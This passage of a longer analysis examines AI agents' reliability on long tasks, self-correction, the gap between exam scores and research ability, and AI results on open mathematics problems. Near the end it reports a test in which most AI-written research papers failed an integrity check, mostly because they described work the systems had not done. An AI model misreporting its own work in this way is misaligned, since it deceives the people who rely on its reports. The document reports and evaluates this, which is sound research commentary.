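Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked for this kind of decline in METR's data on time horizons. He proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a skilled person would take. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour, meaning that it completes half of one-hour tasks, would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model fitted METR's data reasonably well, which Ord took as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part means failing the whole task, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

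The model also predicts how the 80 per cent horizon relates to the 50 per cent horizon. If T is the length of a task and H is the 50 per cent horizon, then:

success rate = 0.5^(T/H)

At a success rate of 0.8, T/H = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32, so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. As a check, a model with an 80 per cent chance of completing each of three stretches of work has a 51 per cent chance of completing all three. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data.

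METR puts Claude Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more, so its 80 per cent horizon should be at least 5 hours 9 minutes. The measured figure was 3 hours 6 minutes according to the news site Blockchain News, which credits the Forecasting Research Institute, and four hours according to Naam. The ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon is therefore at most 0.19 using the first figure, or 0.25 using the second. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was only 0.09.

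These ratios are imprecise. METR (2026) explains that it fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can get a lower 80 per cent horizon. The horizon has still grown quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the longest 80 per cent horizon on 20 April 2026 as 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later, Mythos Preview came close to or passed that forecast.

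### Two explanations for the mismatch

Agents may be most likely to fail early in a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive. The curve adds a number, k, to the half-life model. If k is 1, the risk of failure is constant. If k is higher, the risk rises over time, as in an ageing machine, and if k is lower, it falls. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. Ord gave up the constant half-life in February 2026 because of this result, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

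Hamilton suggests that the human value is lower because people are better at correcting errors. Newer models had a lower risk of failure overall, but k showed no clear relation to a model's size or ability. If k does measure error correction, then better models make fewer mistakes but are no better at recovering from them, which supports the sceptics. Hamilton warns against relying on this finding because the data are limited and METR's own type of curve fits them about equally well.

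The other explanation is that some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 50 hours on the other half. Its risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, yet across all tasks its 50 per cent horizon is 6.9 hours and its 80 per cent horizon is 1.4 hours, a ratio of 0.20. The agent completes most long tasks of the easier kind even though it fails many short tasks of the harder kind.

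Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out this explanation if the 80 per cent horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. Mythos Preview meets that condition on either figure. There is also direct evidence that tasks differ widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, only about 3 per cent of the tasks would have had the same outcome all six times.

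Zhao used these repeated runs to build a better test. If the risk is constant within each task, and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute as short ones, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the risk rises with length. No model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In the older of METR's two data sets, the risk seemed to rise for the five most capable models. In the newer one, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Even a real rise could mean that mistakes accumulate or that longer tasks are harder per minute. The mismatch in Mythos Preview's horizons therefore suggests that no single half-life fits all tasks, but it doesn't show that agents get better at recovering from mistakes as they go on.

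High reliability remains a problem under either explanation. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected to the excitement about Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon because an agent that succeeds half the time isn't reliable. Under the half-life model, a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours implies a 99 per cent horizon of 14 minutes. Fitting a curve to both the 50 per cent horizon and the 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes gives about four minutes with METR's type of curve and two with Hamilton's. Nobody knows which estimate is best. METR says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each approximate length, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty.

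The gap between the horizons need not be permanent. Under the half-life model, cutting the failure rate on tasks of a given length from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon. That would take almost two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, as Ord assumed, and 13 months if it doubles every four.

### How one error leads to another

A score for a finished task doesn't show where the agent went wrong, so Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which they could check every step. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But without written reasoning, even the best open model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B,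 had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Larger models lasted longer, although most of the smaller ones were also almost perfect on the first step. LeCun's formula shows why small differences in accuracy matter over long tasks. If p is the accuracy per step, a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. On a benchmark of single steps, the score would rise by less than one percentage point, which would look like a plateau. In another test, reasoning models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. At 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors were independent, that would correspond to 99.99 and 99.95 per cent accuracy per step.

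Models that don't reason became less accurate per step as the task went on, so LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was too favourable to them. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers the researchers had chosen. When this history contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers it contained, the more mistakes the models made, and larger models were affected no less. This may be because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of mistakes is most likely to be followed by another.

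Reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning rewards the right result, whether or not it is the most likely continuation, and the reasoning models worked through each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

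A fresh start is practical only when the agent needs little of its history. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. An agent on a long project has to recognize which of its earlier conclusions were wrong so that it can discard them and keep what it has learned.

### Finding one's own mistakes

Early experiments suggested that models were bad at correcting their own errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems without outside help. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent, because it replaced more right answers with wrong ones than the reverse. Some earlier studies that reported successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

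Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed that models often miss errors in their own text that they would catch in someone else's. Tsui put the same error in either a user's message or the model's own unfinished answer, and compared how often the model corrected it. The shortfall for the model's own text, which Tsui calls the blind spot, averaged 64.5 per cent, and was 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

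Suppose an agent gets 99 per cent of its steps right. It would catch 90 per cent of the errors in a user's text, but it misses 64.5 per cent of the errors it would otherwise catch when they are its own. It then corrects only about 32 per cent of its own errors and completes a 100-step task about half the time. If it caught its own errors as often as the user's, it would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

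Models often corrected the error when Tsui added the word "Wait" to the unfinished answer. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models were evidently able to correct these errors but usually didn't do so without a prompt. Tsui attributes this to training examples in which people rarely make a mistake and then correct it. Reinforcement learning can teach models to correct themselves, as Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2024. Before the training, a second attempt at competition mathematics lowered a Gemini model's accuracy by 11 percentage points. Afterwards, a second attempt raised it by 4 points.

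A weakness that training can reduce this much isn't structural, at least for problems with definite answers. But Tsui's experiment may make self-correction look easier than it is. A model that knows the correct answer can recognise an error that a researcher has inserted. Its own errors often come from a misunderstanding, which it will probably still have when it checks its work.

### Checks from outside

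An outside check can catch such errors, and a perfect one stops them from compounding. Suppose an agent gets only 5 per cent of its steps right, so it would almost never complete a 100-step task on its own. If a program rejects every wrong step and lets the agent try again, each step takes 20 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 2,000. A task twice as long takes twice as many attempts.

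Proof checkers come closest to this ideal. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step of a proof, so mathematicians don't have to trust the model that wrote it. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Software tests are weaker because they only catch faults that someone thought to test for. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically.

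Majumdar reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, proving that a perfect checker can keep errors from building up if it steps in occasionally. He also compares code, where each part depends mainly on what is near it, with free-form writing, where distant passages depend on one another. The accumulated error in code stays below a certain limit, but in free-form writing it can't fall below a certain level without the checker's help. Free-form writing is also much harder for a program to check.

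Voting is useful when there is no known right answer to check against. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system called MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, it asked a model several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the system accepts a wrong move about once in a million, so it completes the puzzle about 34 per cent of the time. Requiring a lead of four votes raises this to 99 per cent.

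The system has to vote on each step so that later steps don't build on an error. When Sinha and colleagues used majority voting on the running-total task, the tasks models could complete became only slightly longer. Voting also makes a wrong move more likely if most votes share the same mistake. If 40 per cent of votes are right and the other 60 per cent agree on one wrong move, the system picks the right move only 23 per cent of the time. A few of MAKER's moves needed many more votes than the rest, which could be a sign of shared errors. MAKER's researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that showed warning signs, such as a faulty format.

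Each vote in the million-move task required little more than the current position and the rule for the next move, so the task was more like many short problems than one long project. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Voting is harder to apply to such a task because every voter needs the history and may repeat the mistakes in it.

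### Work without a reliable check

Many important decisions, such as which product to develop, have no test that would reveal a mistake early. Other mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, are easy to discover but impossible to undo.

In such work, an agent has to rely on its own judgement. METR included some tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks didn't measure self-correction directly, but a model that is worse than people at judging other people's arguments will probably also miss more of the flaws in its own.

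Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to outside tools, such as programs that run and verify a model's code, and less to larger models. A customer who needs working software has little reason to care about the difference, but it matters a great deal for forecasts, because an agent that is reliable only because tests catch its errors will be much less reliable in work where nobody can write such tests.

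## What examination scores say about research ability

Critics can accept that models pass very hard examinations and still doubt that they can do research. An examination is one of the easiest tasks to check. Someone has already chosen the question and knows the answer, the candidate needs minutes or hours to find it, and the marking is clear. Researchers, by contrast, have to decide for themselves which question deserves a year of work, without knowing whether it has an answer, and their colleagues may still disagree about the result long after publication.

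### Three hard examinations

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) dates from 2023 and has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate or were studying for one wrote the questions. Skilled people from other fields got only 34 per cent right, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. Developers usually report scores on the "Diamond" set, 198 questions that specialists tended to get right and people from other fields tended to get wrong.

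The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover subjects from mathematics to ancient languages, and the organisers left out questions that the leading models of the time could answer. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, from November 2024, consists of unpublished mathematics problems. Each has a definite answer, often a large number, that a program can check and nobody is likely to guess.

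The GPQA scores in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*. Google reported the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese news site QbitAI reported the one for GPT-6 Astra.

| Examination | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 92% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (all models tested, January 2025) | 44% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
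| FrontierMath, hardest tier | about 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Stronger models have come out since February 2026, so the record on Humanity's Last Exam is probably higher now. The two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problem set between them and reduced it from 50 problems to 43.

Even the answer keys are not always reliable. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a 2026 preprint in which researchers at Yale and elsewhere regraded six physics tests. Of 250 model answers that had been marked wrong, only 12 contained an error in physics. On a test called CritPt, one model's score rose from about 32 to 94 per cent, although the new figure covers only the 54 problems the researchers kept and allows four attempts at each. John Sous of Yale concludes that AI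 will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but says it is "not clear yet" whether it can carry out research from start to finish.

### What "PhD-level" leaves out

Companies that call a model "PhD-level" are usually referring to scores like these. Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team, told *MIT Technology Review* that the latest models were now at the frontier of human ability, not just better than 90 per cent of graduate students. He cited GPQA, on which he said human experts score about 70 per cent. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* puts the expert score at 81.2 per cent. That figure is probably inflated, since questions were chosen for GPQA's Diamond set partly because specialists had answered them correctly. The best models score higher than both figures.

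Universities award doctorates for original research, and any examinations only decide who may go on to do it. AI systems have scored much lower on tests closer to research. The AI Index reports that the best systems scored below 20 per cent at replicating published work in astrophysics. On PaperArena, a test of answering questions from the scientific literature, the best system scored 38.8 per cent, while experts with doctorates scored 83.5 per cent.

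Weil doesn't think models are ready to make groundbreaking discoveries. In October 2025, he and other senior OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several open mathematical problems, then deleted their posts when mathematicians pointed out that the model had found the solutions in old papers. He now says OpenAI aims to speed up science, which doesn't require a model to reimagine a whole field.

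### The perfect student

*The Einstein AI model*, published in March 2025 by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues against relying on examinations. Wolf was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had predicted that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf always got top marks at school because he could work out where the teacher was heading and predict the questions. As a doctoral student, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who could invent little that wasn't already in a book.

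Wolf thought Einstein and Newton differed in kind from good students, who excel at answering questions. Discoverers ask a question that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath test only whether a model can find answers that people already know. Wolf expected training of this kind to produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He also expected models to produce very elegant proofs soon, but said he wouldn't count these as breakthroughs. He suggested that a better test would be to give a model the subject of a recent discovery it can't know about and see whether it starts asking the right questions.

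Some of Wolf's examples are weaker than they look. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance examination in Zurich, but Einstein was 16, younger than the normal age of entry, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Wolf also presents CRISPR gene editing as a new use for a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s. Biologists had seen the DNA sequences by then, but experiments confirmed their role in immunity only in 2007, five years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using the system to edit genes. Their idea depended on detailed knowledge of how the system worked.

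Exam skill may therefore be necessary for discovery even though it isn't sufficient. Wolf's own career fits this view. Nearly everyone in a strong doctoral programme has high marks, so marks are a poor guide to who does best there, just as height is a poor guide to who scores most in professional basketball. People with poor marks might have done much worse had they been admitted. Wolf is also concerned with breakthroughs, which he estimates happen once or twice a year. Most scientists never make one, and a model that did ordinary research well could greatly increase scientific output without meeting his standard.

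### From questions to projects

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested how well answering questions predicts success in research. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics divided research projects that interested them into 43 recurring kinds of task, such as working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum, and collected 1,125 questions about these tasks. The best models scored between 60 and 75 per cent, depending on the subject, while GPT-5 scored 86 per cent on GPQA Diamond. GPT-5's scores on the research questions varied by task, from 85 per cent on planning how to make a molecule to 23 per cent on one kind of spectrum.

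The gap between these scores and those on GPQA is weak evidence by itself, because any set of harder questions would lower scores. The small returns from extra reasoning and larger models are more informative. Reasoning helped a lot at first, raising a DeepSeek model's score on one task from 65 to 100 per cent. But when the researchers increased GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high, its score rose by 7 percentage points in chemistry and by no more than 2 in any other subject. GPT-5 was only slightly better than o3 overall and clearly worse on eight kinds of task. With reasoning off, GPT-5 was hardly better than GPT-4o.

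Song and colleagues warn that these results don't mean progress has stalled. They think discovery depends on other skills, such as formulating a problem and interpreting imperfect evidence. But they also found that models from different companies often gave the same wrong answers, and they suggest that the leading models are approaching a plateau because they learn from similar data. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat before 2026, which may also explain the small difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 without reasoning.

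The researchers also gave models eight projects in which the model proposed a hypothesis, a simulation or other program tested it, and the model used the result to improve its next proposal. Scores on the exam questions only partly predicted success on these projects. No model did well on questions about one type of metal compound, yet three models found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 suggestions. Models that scored highly on questions about chemical synthesis often failed to produce a valid multistep route, and the older GPT-4o did best at this task. Evidently a model can search well with patchy knowledge, and can know the individual steps without being able to combine them. The researchers gave all eight projects a fixed goal and an automatic score, so they had already done part of what Wolf considers the hard work.

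### Ideas that lost their lead

A good research idea is difficult to recognise before someone has tried it. In an earlier study, reviewers rated ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above those of human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the system's ideas and 19 of the experts', all about language models. The researchers, who didn't choose their ideas, spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers. Neither they nor the other experts who reviewed the papers knew where the ideas came from.

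| Source of idea | Overall score before (out of 10) | Overall score after |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Language model | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, including novelty, so the model's early lead was misleading. This doesn't prove its ideas were worse, because the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and was not a reasoning model, so newer models may well have better ideas, but their scores could also mislead as long as reviewers judge only proposals.

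### Agents on unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the whole research process. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 for running the model and further money for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and researchers who had spent months on the same questions marked the results.

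The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the project's 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small and unconvincing experiments. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which one of the authors called a "huge leap". Neither agent used half of its budget for running the model. Both had an AI reviewer that repeatedly recommended rejection and found many of the same faults as the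 human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsh, but the AI reviewer had rejected the papers too. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

A larger test gave similar results in November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from specialists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the specialists' conditions, and 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, mostly because they described work that the system hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed. It also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of quality only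 about two-thirds of the time, so its lead over the other systems is uncertain.

AI systems have also had successes. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that a paper by an AI system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI passed the first round of peer review at a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues add that the company had submitted three papers, and that they went to a workshop, which normally has a lower standard than the main conference. Peer review is also partly luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

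### Tests of scientific judgement

When Kahn mentioned progress in scientific judgement, he may have had in mind a test published on 23 November 2026. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Without knowing which was which, graders compared each proposal with a summary of a published paper by James Snyder, a leading researcher in the field. They judged separately which question was more worth answering and which design would answer its question more convincingly.

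GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, but almost all the leading models of 2026 won more often than they lost. 杨 (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news report on the test, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's win rate at 93 per cent. Models did much worse at choosing questions. No OpenAI model won more than half of these comparisons, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was significantly better than Snyder.

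The human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were good, so this result supports Wolf less strongly than it appears to. If graders prefer the better question in only 60 per cent of comparisons, even a model whose questions are always better can't score above 60 per cent. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality in their field is something a model could aim at. The results on design also need some caution, because Snyder wrote many of the papers decades ago, when standards of design were different, and nobody carried out the models' proposals. The ideas in Si's study lost their lead when they were carried out.

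*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Anthropic's benchmark for judging AI safety proposals, reduced the problem of disagreement among researchers. Experienced researchers discussed their differences, and the benchmark kept only 92 comparisons on which they had clear preferences. Another researcher would agree with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, while random guessing would score 50 per cent. With so few comparisons, chance could move the model's score by about 10 percentage points, which is probably not enough to match the researchers.

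Models are better at judging work when the standard is clear. In a preprint described in GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in medical papers. Human reviewers in a 2008 study found 27 per cent, but nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first serious one.

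Models have also improved at choosing experiments once someone else has set the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight problems in AI development, while a separate agent wrote the code. They compared each model with the best attempt by at least two human experts. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

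The quality of the models' final results showed no such acceleration, doubling steadily about every 15 months. The two trends are compatible because progress on a problem usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.98 after 20 hours of computing and 1.00 after 40. A model that is always 0.02 ahead reaches 1.00 in half the time, although its results are hardly better. The fast trend therefore matters most to a company that is short of computing power. It also applies to problems that Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made easy to check.

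### What a higher score predicts

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, models' scores on the GPQA exam more than doubled, and their research skills, such as designing experiments, also improved. A large rise in exam scores is therefore some evidence that models have become more useful in research, especially for technical work on a problem that a person has chosen.

Exam scores are less closely related to success in complete research projects, because they can measure much of the technical skill required but almost none of the ability to choose a question worth asking. Suppose a project succeeds only if the question is worth asking and the technical work is sound. If one question in ten is worth asking, raising the share of sound work from 40 to 90 per cent increases the success rate from 4 to 9 per cent. Perfect technical work would add only one more percentage point, while doubling the share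 of good questions would raise the rate from 9 to 18 per cent.

GPQA was also nearly saturated by the end of 2025, so its scores could hardly reflect the gains that OpenAI later measured on real research tasks. Developers seem to have moved on from such examinations. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by Mowshowitz, lists the main charts for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the three examinations is among them, and most of the charts cover longer or more practical work.

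For now, exam scores, whether flat or rising, are poor evidence of whether research ability has levelled off or models are about to do research alone. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the original authors began to accept the results, that would be much better evidence of research ability than another record exam score.

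## Whether models can produce new theory

In 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, but some critics still say that models cannot produce anything truly new. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much human mathematicians contributed to the results. Much of the rest is about the word "new", which people use for at least four different achievements.

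### Four kinds of achievement

The most modest way for a model to contribute new theory is to recombine known methods, for example by applying a technique from one field in another. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described a contribution of roughly this kind in September 2025. He and a colleague were stuck on a step in a proof about quantum computing, and after some wrong suggestions GPT-5 proposed a function that got them past it. Aaronson thought the model might have seen something similar in its training data, but said he would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it.

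A researcher can also solve an open problem that someone else has posed. The answer is then new, although the methods may be old.

Inventing a method is different again, because a method is useful for more than one problem. Sergei Stepanov invented one in 1969 to give an elementary proof of a theorem that André Weil had first proved in the early 1940s.

The most ambitious achievement is a new theory with new concepts. Newton treated gravity as a force, while Einstein's general relativity treats it as the curvature of space and time, which let physicists ask questions that would have made no sense before. Read strictly, the claim that models produce no new theory applies only to achievements like this one.

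### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether models can produce new theory. Developers would train a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The model would start with much of the material. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity bends light, and mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. The model would still have to realise that gravity could be described as curvature instead of a force, and then find the right equations. It could check them against the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had known since 1859 didn't quite match Newton's predictions.

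Researchers have trained models on old texts, though for other purposes. Ranke-4B, a family of models made for historical research at the universities of Zurich and Cologne, includes one whose training text stops in 1913. It was trained on 80 billion tokens, less than 6 per cent of the number used for Chinchilla. A model this small would probably fail Hassabis's test even if larger models can be original. A success could also mislead, because scans of old books may contain later forewords and a researcher who knows the answer may give it away in the prompts. Wolf's proposal to test models on recent discoveries avoids the shortage of text because it can use a full-sized modern model.

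### The argument from training data

If Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon*, are right, no language model could pass either test. They argue that models can only fill in gaps within their training data. A task lies beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it requires going outside the convex hull of the training data, needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't contain, or depends on information from after the training. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, such as the triangle between three points.

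To test this, they measured a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They also had a language model write programs to generate data for the same experiment, giving it first basic values and then the full procedure. In the generated data, voltage, current and resistance were almost perfectly consistent, with a typical discrepancy of about 5 × 10^−17 ohms. The discrepancy in the real data was about 6 × 10^−3 ohms, because instruments make independent errors. Even with the full procedure, the generated voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts and never reached the range in which the diodes limit the voltage.

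This is a good reason never to accept a model's invented data as measurements, but it is weak evidence about whether models can make discoveries. A discrepancy of 10^−17 is typical of a program that calculates one quantity from the other two and rounds the result. A physicist who had to make up readings for an unfamiliar circuit would probably get the noise wrong too, and theorists normally start from real measurements.

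The conditions are also doubtful. Suppose each item in the training data consists of the answers to three yes-or-no questions, written as zeros and ones. The eight possible items are the corners of a cube, and the convex hull of any seven corners doesn't contain the eighth. The same is true for any number of questions. If we encode text this way, every sentence missing from the training data lies beyond the horizon, including sentences that models write easily. The condition about later information applies equally to people, and a search tool or a file of new data removes it. The condition about causal reasoning is hard to test, because a critic can always attribute a model's success to reasoning in the training data.

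A better version of the argument is that pretrained models tend to write what is likely, and a revolutionary idea is unlikely given everything written before it. But a model can still produce an unlikely idea if it makes enough attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the idea, a million independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once. The hard part is recognising the idea among the bad ones, which is much easier in mathematics than in most other subjects.

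Kimuya and colleagues regard the horizon as built into any model that writes one token after another. That would be plausible if such a model couldn't plan, backtrack or check its output, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on formal planning tasks and o4-mini's change of method in the river-crossing puzzle count against this, at least where the rules are clear. Models are less reliable at checking themselves, but they can organise checks. Anthropic has published an account of a 54-hour session in which one copy of Claude directed others in an attempt on the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. It gave each copy a written brief, usually with a forecast of the outcome. Each copy also had to try its argument on a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false, because an argument that seemed to work there too had to contain a mistake.

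### From Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, some famous and others that had received little attention. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing system called Aristotle solved number 728, an open problem, mostly by recombining known methods. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, judged that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, but noted that similar results with similar proofs already existed.

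In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, for example, has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, eventually staying below n^1.01 or n to any other fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements with more pairs than this limit allows.

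Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in July that the company's best model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians had tried for 87 years to settle the conjecture, which is about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. A counterexample is a specific list of formulas, so a computer can check it directly. Both results answered questions people had posed, and neither required a new theory.

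The Riemann Hypothesis states that infinitely many zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. In August, Claude failed to prove this, but in the attempt it found a way to show that more than two thirds of them do. Brian Conrey had proved it for two fifths in 1989, and later work had added less than two percentage points. Anthropic presents the result as an extension of other mathematicians' ideas. People could also work with the result. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a slightly better bound by Knausgård from October.

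In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down by developing an infinite value. The official wording allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI proved that a flow can break down under such a force. Physicists might care more about a flow that breaks down without one.

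A dispute over credit followed. Alpöge had worked on the problem for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. On 31 August he posted two cryptic words, which OpenAI took to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. Hindustan Times reports that the next day OpenAI set a powerful model to work on a group of mathematical problems, using computing resources worth millions of dollars. OpenAI announced its solution a week later, hours after Buckmaster described his progress with Alpöge. Their work built on a programme by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it. Understanding AI reports that critics accused OpenAI of bullying the pair.

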